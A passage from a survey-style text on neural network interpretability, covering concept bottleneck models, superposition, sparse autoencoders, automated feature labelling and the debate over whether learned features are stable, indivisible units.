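| Concepts from a language model, every picture labelled | 69.1% | too costly to run |
| Label-free bottleneck | 58.1% | 62.2% |

With so few concepts, a person can check a decision. In one case the model wrongly diagnosed a skin cancer because of a high score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that score to zero corrected the diagnosis. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that even sparse models with random words remain far more accurate than chance, so limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage without eliminating it. They also point out that $g$ is still a black box and nobody has a systematic way to check whether it learned the intended concepts.

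### Bottlenecks for language models

The first concept bottlenecks for text classified whole passages. Text Bottleneck Models, from 2024, had GPT-4 propose concepts and score each text on them. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) notes that this required several queries per text, which limited the tests to about 250 texts from each data set. Its method works on data sets of over 500,000 texts and can also generate text. For hate speech, *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) used single adjectives as concepts because people can easily understand and check them. *Concept Layers* (2025) criticises the earlier designs for depending on an outside language model and for placing the concepts only at the last layer. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) places concepts at several layers, but learns them instead of starting from a list.

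The largest attempt so far with named concepts is Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained from scratch at the company Guide Labs. They first built a list of more than 33,000 concepts, from broad topics such as politics to features of style such as sarcasm, and trained an annotator to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. No list that long can cover everything in language, so the model also has a larger set of unknown concepts, which it learns without labels. Before predicting a word, it replaces its last activation $h$ with a sum:

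$$\bar{h} = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

Here $k_i$ and $K_i$ are the strength and direction of known concept $i$, $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the strength and direction of unknown concept $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains of $h$. The score for a word $y$ is the dot product of $\bar{h}$ with the word's vector $W_y$, so each known concept contributes exactly $k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y)$. If "tennis" has a strength of 0.9 and its direction has a dot product of 2 with the vector for "racket", it adds 1.8 to the score for "racket". A user can make a concept more or less prominent in the output by changing its strength.

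Training penalizes overlap between the known and unknown parts, and randomly drops $\varepsilon$ so that the model doesn't depend on it. The method reduced performance modestly. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller models, the reduction did not grow with scale, while concept predictions became more accurate and less of the output passed through $\varepsilon$.

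The sum is exact however the total is divided among its three parts, so most of the credit in an exact attribution may still go to concepts that nobody has named. Exactness also does not prevent leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that has also absorbed information about gender. Its contribution to a word would be numerically correct, and changing its strength would change the score exactly as predicted, but a reader who saw the label "sports" would not know that gender had played a part.

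## How are units found when nobody has listed the concepts?

A list of concepts written in advance contains only what its author thought of. Someone testing a basketball classifier would probably ask about balls and hoops, and might never ask about jerseys. Discovery methods instead search the network's activations for patterns that recur across many inputs, which are named afterwards.

### Clustering pieces of pictures

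In 2019 Ghorbani and colleagues built ACE (automated concept-based explanation), which takes four steps to find the concepts a network uses to recognize a class of pictures, such as police vans.

1. Cut 50 pictures of the class into segments at three scales, from 15 large segments per picture to 80 small ones, to capture textures, parts and whole objects.
2. Enlarge each segment to the size of a full picture and record the network's activation for it.
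3. Group the segments with similar activations, and discard any that are far from the centre of their group.
4. Treat each group as if a person had collected it as examples of a concept, and calculate its TCAV score for the class.

Tyres and police lettering were important to the network's classification of police vans, but asphalt was not. Thirty people picked the odd one out of six images correctly 99% of the time with ACE's groups and 97% of the time with hand-labelled concepts. When Ghorbani and colleagues removed the five most important concepts from correctly classified images, the network misclassified more than 80% of them.

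They also pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes they tested, the network still classified the picture correctly more than 80% of the time, so the arrangement of the parts hardly matters for those classes.

ACE can only find concepts that occupy a region of the picture, which excludes "at night" or "seen from above". It also puts each segment in exactly one group, so a red wheel must be grouped with either red things or wheels. For language models, the unsupervised method in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) similarly learns a dictionary by making each activation as similar as possible to its single nearest entry. A headline about tennis in England would need an entry for that combination, whereas a method that adds entries together could use "tennis" and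 "England" and reuse both elsewhere.

### More concepts than dimensions

Researchers have to search for directions because concepts rarely have their own neurons. One explanation for this is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its activation has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles.

Suppose a network has to fit three concepts into two dimensions, and spaces their directions 120 degrees apart.

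| Concept | Direction |
|---|---|
| Tennis | (1, 0) |
| Cooking | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Rain | (−0.5, −0.87) |

A text about tennis alone has the activation (1, 0). Its strength is 1 along the tennis direction and −0.5 along each of the others. Networks routinely apply an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Here it leaves the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. For a text about rain at a tennis match, the two directions add up to (0.5, −0.87), and each of the two concepts has a strength of 0.5 instead of 1. If all three concepts occur together, their directions add up to zero, so the activation is the same as if none were present.

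These errors are called interference, and how much they matter depends on how often concepts occur together. If each concept independently occurs in 1% of texts, only about 2% of the texts about tennis also involve cooking or rain. If each occurs in half of all texts, the figure is 75%. Superposition therefore works better when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent.

The example also shows why neurons can be polysemantic. The second number in the activation is positive for cooking, negative for rain and zero for tennis, so it doesn't correspond to a single concept.

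In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. For three features of equal importance and sparsity, the best arrangement is the triangle used above.

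Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far these results extend to real networks. But real networks certainly have enough room for superposition. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the standard result that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In the pentagon, reading one feature while a neighbour is also active gives 1.31 instead of 1. With thousands of dimensions, the error from any one other feature can be far smaller.

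Another of the small networks had too little room to store two features that always occurred together, so it stored only their sum. Such a network has a single unit for what an observer would call two concepts, and no analysis of its activations could separate them.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to recover concepts from superposition. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $\phi(x)$ into a strength for each of $m$ learned features, where $m$ is usually much larger than the number of dimensions:

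$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(\phi(x) - b_d) + b_e\big)_i.$$

The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

$$\hat{\phi}(x) = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

$W$ is a matrix with one row for each feature, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constant vectors. Training sets all of these numbers by minimizing, over millions of activations, a loss such as

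$$\|\phi(x) - \hat{\phi}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second keeps most of the strengths at zero. The directions normally have a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths. Instead of using a penalty, some designs keep a fixed number of the strongest features, such as 80 out of 65,536, and set the rest to zero.

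Accuracy alone isn't enough, because different strengths can rebuild the same activation perfectly. The three directions in the table add up to zero, so strengths of 1, 0 and 0 for tennis, cooking and rain give the activation (1, 0), but so do 2, 1 and 1, or 5, 4 and 4. The penalty is smallest for 1, 0 and 0, which is the only one of these that describes a text about tennis alone. An SAE relies on the assumption that the sparsest description is the right one, as the search for interactions did.

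Each feature has an encoder row in $W$, which determines when it fires (when its strength is above zero), and a decoder direction $d_i$, which determines what it adds to the rebuilt activation. The loss does not require the row and the direction to match.

A sum of directions also leaves out how concepts relate to each other. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that adding vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" gives the same total for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". A dictionary could have separate entries for cats as subject and cats as object, but it would need one for every combination of word and position, which they consider unlikely. They propose that networks multiply each word's vector by a vector for its role, then add the results. When they replaced networks' representations with ones built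 from this formula, behaviour changed little. This held for large language models as well as small networks, which is good evidence that a list of active concepts can omit something the network uses.

### Writing and checking the labels

An SAE produces directions and strengths but no names. There are tens of thousands of features, too many for people to name by hand, so researchers have a language model name them. *DLM-Scope* (2026) describes a typical procedure.

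1. Run the network on a large collection of text and save passages on which the feature fires, mainly those where it is strongest.
2. Show these passages to a language model with the relevant words marked, and ask for a short description. This becomes the label.
3. Give the language model the label and new, unmarked passages, some of which activate the feature, and ask which ones should.
4. Score the label by how often the answers are correct.

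Researchers first applied this approach to neurons. Zhang and Wang recount that in 2023 researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used the labels to predict each neuron's activation on every word of new passages, and the predictions from only about 1,000 labels had a correlation of 0.8 or more with the true activations. In a cheaper method from 2024, a model predicted only whether a passage activates the unit, which cut the cost of labelling 1.5 million features from roughly $200,000 to $1,300.

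The choice of passages affects the label. Using only the passages on which the feature fires most strongly tends to give labels that are too narrow, and using passages from the whole range of activation gives labels that are too broad unless the sample is balanced. The test passages matter too, because a label such as "sport" easily separates tennis reports from random text even if the feature fires only on tennis. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore includes harder passages, on which the feature does not fire but another feature with a similar direction does. It also has two language models test each other's labels.

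Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that one popular test of feature labels can be passed without the label. In the test, a language model judges whether the marked words in a passage fit the label. In the GPT-2 tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of learned features, passages that activated the feature had 1.9 marked words on average, and the others had 3.6. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and the text, and checks only whether the number of marks differs from the number the software puts on non-activating passages. The rule was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the labels.

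The language models don't seem to have exploited this flaw, since removing it did not change the score of the one model Chen retested. Labels also contain real information. On ordinary passages, one model's predictions correlated at 0.33 with the features' true strengths when it had the right labels, and at 0.01 when Chen shuffled them. But a score of 84% means little by itself if counting marks gives 97%, so Chen recommends also reporting the best score obtainable without the label.

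The labels people use in practice can be worse than those in careful experiments. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) looked up 140 features on Neuronpedia that distinguish good summaries from bad ones. Of these, 27 had no label, and one small language model had written all the other labels from the examples that activated each feature most strongly. Fifty labels described topics with no evident connection to judging text. Either those features respond to something unexpected or their labels are wrong, and the labels alone aren't enough to tell which. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) discards every feature whose label predicts its activations poorly and uses the rest to explain why a text looks machine-written.

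### Five requirements for a set of units

Because a label describes only one feature, a dictionary of perfectly labelled features might still have ten for "tennis" and none for "rain". Zhang and Wang therefore ask what properties a whole set of units needs to serve as the basis of an explanation. They call the units in such a set atomic interpretable units, meaning that they are atomic for the reader, though not necessarily in the network.

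Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of concepts to be explained and $U$ the set of units. Ideally, concepts and units match one to one. A map is injective if it never sends two elements to the same element, and surjective if it reaches every element of the target set. Applying both properties to the maps in each direction between $U$ and $\mathcal{C}$ gives four requirements, and Zhang and Wang add a fifth to help the reader.

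| Requirement | Follows from | How Zhang and Wang estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per concept | $U \to \mathcal{C}$ is injective | Similarity between features' directions |
| Every concept covered | $U \to \mathcal{C}$ is surjective | Error in the rebuilt activations |
| One concept per unit | $\mathcal{C} \to U$ is injective | How well a label predicts a feature's strength |
| No unused units | $\mathcal{C} \to U$ is surjective | Share of features that never or hardly ever fire |
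| Few active units per input | The reader's limits | Number of features that fire |

The fifth requirement is independent of the others. A dictionary could pair concepts and units perfectly and still activate a thousand features on one sentence, too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

Strictly speaking, the four mapping properties overlap. A map from units to concepts assigns each unit exactly one concept by definition, so the third requirement is already met. If that map is both injective and surjective, the pairing is perfect and the reverse map adds nothing. The four requirements are still worth separating because real dictionaries aren't perfect pairings and can fail in four different ways.

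Dictionary size alone can cause some of these failures. If there are fewer features than concepts, some concepts share a feature or have none, and if there are more, some features are unused or duplicate others. In one SAE with 34 million features, about 65% never fired. The requirements can also conflict. Across 246 SAEs, those that better preserved the network's performance tended to have less predictable labels (rank correlation −0.66).

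The greatest difficulty is that nobody has the set of concepts $\mathcal{C}$. Whether "tennis" and "tennis in England" are one concept or two depends on how finely concepts are divided, and a feature can meet the requirements under one division but not another. Zhang and Wang accept this and define the requirements relative to a stated level of detail, so their measurements are indirect.

### Are the features that matter most the clearest?

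Most evaluations average over all features equally, but a few features do much of the work. Zhang and Wang define a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total strength:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}.$$

A feature's dominance is its share of the total firing strength, so three features that fire with strengths of 6, 3 and 1 have dominances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In the median SAE, the ten features that fired most often accounted for 7.8% of the total, although the dictionaries held at least 4,000 features. Mistakes about dominant features would spoil more explanations than mistakes about rare ones.

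Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs, mostly from models with between 70 million and 2.7 billion parameters. They sorted each SAE's features by average dominance and sampled from each quarter. A small language model, Mistral-7B, wrote a short label for each sampled feature from the 20 passages where the feature was strongest. Mistral-7B then used the label to rank three new passages on which the feature's strength was high, medium and low. An answer counted only if the whole order was right, so guessing would succeed one time in six.

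They chose this task because simpler tests can miss obvious faults. Suppose a feature fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, but on only 0.01% of words, and its label is just "Socrates". A random sample of text will probably mention neither, so the label correctly predicts that the feature never fires on that sample and gets a perfect score. The ranking task always includes passages where the feature fires.

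Labels for the most dominant quarter of features gave the right order 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the other three quarters. The dominant features did worse in 65.2% of the SAEs. With so many SAEs, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small: 2.3 percentage points is less than half a question out of the 20 for each feature. The difference also varied with the design of the SAE, from 5.9 points worse for dominant features in one design to 1.7 points better in another.

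The result also depends on the language models that write and use the labels. Zhang and Wang repeated the test on six SAEs with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as writer, judge or both. Dominant features did worse on average in every combination, but the gap ranged from 3.3 to 18.8 points. The gap for these six SAEs was already unusually large with Mistral-7B alone, at 11.3 points, about five times the overall average. On two other SAEs with gaps of around 10 points, a simpler test of only whether the feature fires showed no gap.

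The ranking task also doesn't directly measure whether a feature represents one concept, as Zhang and Wang acknowledge. A feature that fires only on "the" might vary in strength for reasons that no short label could capture. It would then do badly on the task even though it represents only one concept. A feature that represents two concepts could still do well if its label named both.

To avoid using language models, they trained 210 SAEs on artificial activations made from known concepts. They measured how reliably one particular concept was present when a feature fired, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means always. The dominant quarter scored 0.08 to 0.09, and the others scored 0.10 to 0.11. This supports the direction of the main result, but the difference between the groups is tiny compared with how far both are from 1.

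The pattern is less consistent in larger models. Dominant features did worse in 75% of SAEs for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but in only 42 to 50% of SAEs for three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. These results are a good reason to check dominant features separately before relying on them, but not strong evidence that dominant features are generally less clear than the rest.

### Two features, one direction

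The evidence on duplication is stronger and doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. Zhang and Wang call two features redundant if the cosine similarity of their directions is at least 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature. This ratio was above 1 in 71.5% of the SAEs. Similar directions are an imperfect sign of similar meaning, but features with more similar directions tended to have more similar labels.

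Redundant features don't necessarily fire together. In an SAE for the small language model Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired on the same word only seven times. Yet the cosine similarity of their directions was 0.74, an angle of about 42 degrees. The directions are far from identical, but two random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions would be almost at right angles.

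To test whether the directions have similar effects, Zhang and Wang added each one to the model's activation on prompts such as "The committee's primary", where neither feature was active. Adding either direction usually made "aim" more likely as the next word, by similar amounts. Two unrelated directions, added for comparison, had a much weaker effect. They chose "aim" after some exploration, so the result shows that directions can have similar effects but not how often they do.

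Zhang and Wang call this pattern sharding. Only one of the pair fires at a time, so the number of active features stays low and standard measures of sparsity don't reveal the pattern. An explanation would point to "the" in one sentence and a possessive in another, without showing that the two features do much the same thing. If an engineer switched off one feature to remove an effect, the other could still produce it.

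Whether these two features count as one unit or two depends on the question. The difference between "the" and "whose" matters when explaining what activated the feature, but not when explaining what happened next. *From Input to Output* (2026) separately describes what activates each feature and what it does to the output, then rates how well the evidence connects the two descriptions. These two features would have different input labels and perhaps the same output label.

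### Does a feature fire whenever it should?

A feature can miss most of the passages that fit its label, even if every passage that activates it fits. To measure how often this happens, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and measured what fraction of those activated the feature. They call this fraction the feature's sensitivity. For a feature that fires on "watermelon", the new passages might mention a watermelon sorbet or a watermelon-eating contest.

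They worked from example passages rather than from the label, because an overly broad label could also cause a low sensitivity score. They tested features from a million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, and 1,347 of them had a label score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. About 6% of these high-scoring features therefore failed to activate on at least half of the passages that should have activated them.

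People compared some of the failed passages with the originals, without knowing which were which, to check whether the failures were poor imitations. They rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature. Poor imitation is therefore an unlikely explanation. The feature may track a narrower property that the network detects and people don't notice.

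Low sensitivity matters most when someone draws a conclusion from a feature not firing. If a "harmful request" feature fires on only some harmful requests, its absence from an explanation doesn't show that the network failed to recognise the request as harmful.

The true proportion of insensitive features may well differ from 6%. Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples, as well as those that stopped firing on a shortened passage. Only about a fifth of the features in the million-feature dictionary remained, and these were probably the simpler ones.

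Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. All seven SAE designs tested on smaller dictionaries showed the same decline. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" fails to activate where a more specific one such as "algebra" does. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately, but their features fail to activate on more of the passages that seem to match them.

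## Can the units that are found be broken down further?

The number of features chosen for a sparse autoencoder's dictionary affects what the features are and how reliably they fire. If a network built its activations from a fixed set of indivisible parts, a good method would find the same parts with any large enough dictionary and from any random starting point. Several studies have found that sparse autoencoders don't do this. Peng and colleagues argue that the indivisible parts exist anyway, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them.

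### Splitting and absorption

Leask and colleagues recount an early example of feature splitting. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three features instead: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

In absorption, the general feature remains but stops firing on some of its cases. Peng and colleagues looked for a feature that fires on words beginning with "a". The best one in a dictionary of 512 features fired on 96% of the words beginning with "ab", but the best one in a dictionary of 2,048 fired on only 24% of them, because a separate feature for "ab" fired instead. The label "begins with a" would therefore be wrong for most words beginning with "ab", such as "about".

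Both effects follow from the preference for sparse descriptions. Suppose "animal" and "bird" have directions of length 1 at right angles, and a text about a bird has the activation animal + bird. Two features, one for each direction, rebuild it with strengths of 1 and 1, a total of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them rebuilds it just as well with a strength of √2, about 1.41. The description is therefore sparser when the dictionary has one feature for birds and another for all other animals, which leaves no feature that fires for every animal.

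Dorrell (2026) proved in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that this is unavoidable for an ideal dictionary trained with a penalty on total strength. Let $z_j$ be the strength of feature $j$, $\mu_j$ its average strength, and $\theta_{ij}$ the angle between the directions of features $i$ and $j$. At an optimum, $-\cos\theta_{ij}$ must lie within the range that $(z_j - \mu_j)/\mu_j$ covers on inputs where feature $i$ is off. Suppose feature $i$ is "animal" and feature $j$ is "bird", and "bird" fires only when "animal" does. Then $z_j = 0$ whenever "animal" is off, so $(z_j - \mu_j)/\mu_j$ is always −1 on those inputs. The cosine must therefore be 1, which means the two features would have to share one direction.

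So if a general feature disappears, this is not evidence that the network lacks the general concept. Dorrell also shows that such a dictionary keeps splitting its categories as it widens. In the limit, which no real dictionary approaches, every distinct direction in the data gets its own feature.

### Stitching dictionaries together

A larger dictionary of features might contain new information, or only the old information in smaller pieces. Leask and colleagues tested for this with a method they call stitching. They trained eight sparse autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, then copied single features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the error in the rebuilt activations fell, the feature had added information the smaller dictionary lacked, but if the error rose, the smaller dictionary already covered that information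 and the reconstruction now included it twice.

Features whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with everything in the smaller dictionary usually reduced the error. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 fell below this threshold when compared with the smallest. One of them fires on "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this feature was active, the smallest dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. The smallest dictionary was missing much of the information about this phrase rather than describing it in coarser terms.

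The larger dictionary's remaining features could replace similar ones in the smaller dictionary. Some resembled several of the smaller dictionary's features at once, which is the opposite of splitting. Leask and colleagues explain this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can instead have nine features, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time, which is sparser but adds no information.

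### A dictionary of a dictionary

To see whether large dictionaries contain such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of the first. The second had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". It also broke a feature for rugby into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words beginning with "R", and one for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

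The language model GPT-4o mini was given descriptions of a feature's parts and had to choose which of five features the parts belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder about the same size as the second autoencoder.

However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest could be noise, or it could be whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The quiz can't show which, because the four wrong answers were random features. "Scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" are enough to tell Einstein from rugby or Android, but not from Max Planck. The experiment is good evidence that features share parts, but weaker evidence that nothing indivisible is left once the shared parts are removed.

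### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders whose training differed only in the random seed. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features depended more on the seed than those trained with a sparsity penalty, even at the same sparsity. They conclude that the set of features an autoencoder learns is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

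Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often the same feature appears in different training runs. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match, meaning a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to that average, since many had a match in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

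The unstable features mattered less individually. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the rebuilt activations and to next-word prediction than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their descriptions were more likely to mention fragments of words (39% against 11%).

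Unstable features could be noise, or different runs could be dividing the same region of the activation space in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues favour the second explanation, because the unstable directions from one run lie mostly within the space spanned by those from another. The autoencoder would then be like a method that cannot tell size and brightness from a rotated mixture of the two. But the shared space has an effective dimension of about 60% of the full activation space, so recovering it repeatedly is a much weaker result than recovering the same direction repeatedly.

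The number of features also affects stability. When Peng and colleagues repeated their training with a new seed, 92% of features had a match when there were 512 features, 87% when there were 4,096 and 55% when there were 32,768. This probably explains part of the gap between the 30% and the 75%, though the two studies also used different models.

### The case for atoms

Peng and colleagues start from a postulate. A network's representation of an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, is

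$$f(x) = A\,z(x),$$

where the columns of $A$ are the directions of $M$ atoms and $z(x)$ lists their strengths, of which at most $K$ are above zero. $M$ can be far larger than $d$. They also assume that small sets of atoms don't nearly cancel. For some constant $\gamma > 0$, $\|Av\| \ge \gamma\|v\|$ for every list $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries. Two different sets of strengths then always give different activations, so the strengths can in principle be worked out from the activation.

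Suppose that a rival dictionary has $m$ directions, uses at most $k$ of them per input, and also reproduces every activation exactly. If the inputs are varied enough to explore every combination of $K$ atoms, Peng and colleagues prove three things:

- The rival cannot have $k < K$.
- If $m = M$ and $k = K$, it is the same dictionary in a different order.
- If $m < M$, then $k \ge 2K$, so some inputs take at least twice as many directions to describe.

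Their invented word "sidewalktree" illustrates the third point, because a vocabulary that relies on it needs two words for a tree standing alone.

According to the theorem, if a sparse exact description exists, it is the only efficient one. The theorem doesn't show that any real network has such a description, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's conclusion is so strong that it could count against the postulate.

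To make the theory testable, they prove what they call the recovery principle, which concerns dictionaries too small to hold every atom. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs in which atom $i$ is present, and let $p_{(j)}$ be the $j$-th largest of these fractions. A dictionary of size $m$, trained with the right limit on active features, approximately recovers every atom for which

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_{(j)},$$

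where $C$ is a constant. An atom is safe if it is common enough compared with all the atoms that don't fit, taken together. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the $j$-th most common atom is proportional to $1/j^2$, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as the square root of $m$, so a dictionary has to become four times larger to double it. In simulations, autoencoders recovered many more atoms than this.

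The principle nonetheless gives a clear prediction. Common features found by a small dictionary should remain in larger ones, rather than being divided forever.

### Testing the theory on two embedding models

An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, for uses such as search. Peng and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings that two such models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, produced from about 90 million texts. The autoencoders' dictionaries had from 512 to 131,072 features.

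In the dictionaries with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Comparing features by when they fire instead of by direction gave 59.7% and 66.4%. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, such as one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. For principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, at most 15% matched, and usually about 1%. Principal components are a weak baseline, however, because they must all be at right angles, and two with similar variance can rotate into each other when the data change slightly.

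The theory also predicts that features lost to splitting will return. Peng and colleagues give the example of "pet", "cat" and "dog", where every cat and dog is a pet.

| Features available | What the dictionary learns | Does one feature fire for every pet? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Pet", with a little "cat" and "dog" mixed in | Yes |
| 2 | "Pet + cat" and "pet + dog" | No |
| 3 | "Pet", "cat" and "dog" | Yes |

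The mixed directions are called molecules. The feature for words beginning with "a" fired on 96% of the "ab" words in the smallest dictionary and 24% in the dictionary of 2,048 features, but on 95% in the largest. The largest Gemini dictionary also contained 114,762 pairs in which a broad feature usually fired whenever a narrower one did. One chain of these pairs ran from food to potatoes to hash browns.

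### How far do the two sides conflict?

Both sides agree that small dictionaries are incomplete and that large ones can contain combinations. They disagree about whether the combinations eventually come apart.

Differences in sparsity explain much of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active features in their smaller dictionaries and 128 in the two largest. When they allowed 128 in the smaller ones too, the "a" feature stopped vanishing and returning. Too strict a limit, rather than the size of the dictionary, may therefore have caused it to disappear. The change also lowered persistence at 4,096 features, to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron, so the headline figure of 70% depends partly on the limit chosen.

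Dorrell's proof and the recovery principle are compatible for a similar reason. A penalty on total strength always rewards merging "animal" with "bird", but a limit on the number of active features does not once there is room for both. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 dictionaries with a penalty, so both theories would predict combinations such as "Einstein".

However, nobody knows the true $K$ for a real network, so a defender of atoms can blame any split on too strict a limit. The theory needs a way to set the limit without referring to whether features split. Peng and colleagues point to a proposal to choose the limit that makes the learned directions most nearly perpendicular to one another. In their dictionaries, the median similarity between features for different "a" prefixes fell from 0.144 at 32,768 features to 0.008 at 131,072.

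The threshold for a match is also loose, since a cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees. If "pet" and "cat" are at right angles, the molecule halfway between them has a similarity of 0.707 with each, so it would count as a match for "pet". A feature could therefore pass as persistent when it had split into two equal parts. Peng and colleagues' stricter criterion helps by rejecting any pair in which either feature has a second partner above 0.7. Under this criterion, match rates between dictionaries trained on different text fell only slightly, to between 25% and 57%.

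The two groups also break features down in opposite directions. Leask and colleagues rebuilt the features of a large dictionary from a small set of parts. Peng and colleagues took a feature from their 4,096-feature dictionary that fired on the word "transform", electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and rebuilt its direction almost exactly from 17 features of the largest dictionary. Arithmetic alone cannot determine which features are compounds. "Pet + cat" is the sum of "pet" and "cat", but "pet" is also half the sum of "pet + cat" and "pet − cat". Choosing between these descriptions requires assuming that the right one is sparse. A more direct test would train a second autoencoder on the 131,072 Gemini directions. If they are atoms, it should fail to rebuild them from a few shared parts.

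The evidence for atoms so far comes from embedding models, while Leask and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues studied the internal activations of models that predict the next word. An embedding summarizes a finished text, but an internal activation must also carry the information that later layers need. Peng and colleagues describe testing such activations as a natural next step.

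Even a perfectly stable feature may mean nothing to a person, because these tests compare only directions and firing patterns, not what they represent. Stable features do tend to be easier to interpret. Gerasimov and colleagues found 4.5 times as many features with perfectly predictive labels among the stable features as among the unstable ones. But a plausible label doesn't prove that a feature is a real unit. They cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on networks with random, untrained parameters also produced features with plausible labels.

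### Choosing units by the length of the description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, offer a way to choose units without deciding whether atoms exist. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend, and prefer the dictionary that needs the shortest message for a given accuracy. If an input activates $L_0$ of the $D$ features, the message takes at most about

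$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits, where $B$ is the number of bits for each strength and $\log_2 D$ is the number needed to say which feature it belongs to. The friend also needs the dictionary, but only once, so its cost per input becomes negligible with enough data. Larger units reduce $L_0$, but it takes a larger dictionary to hold them.

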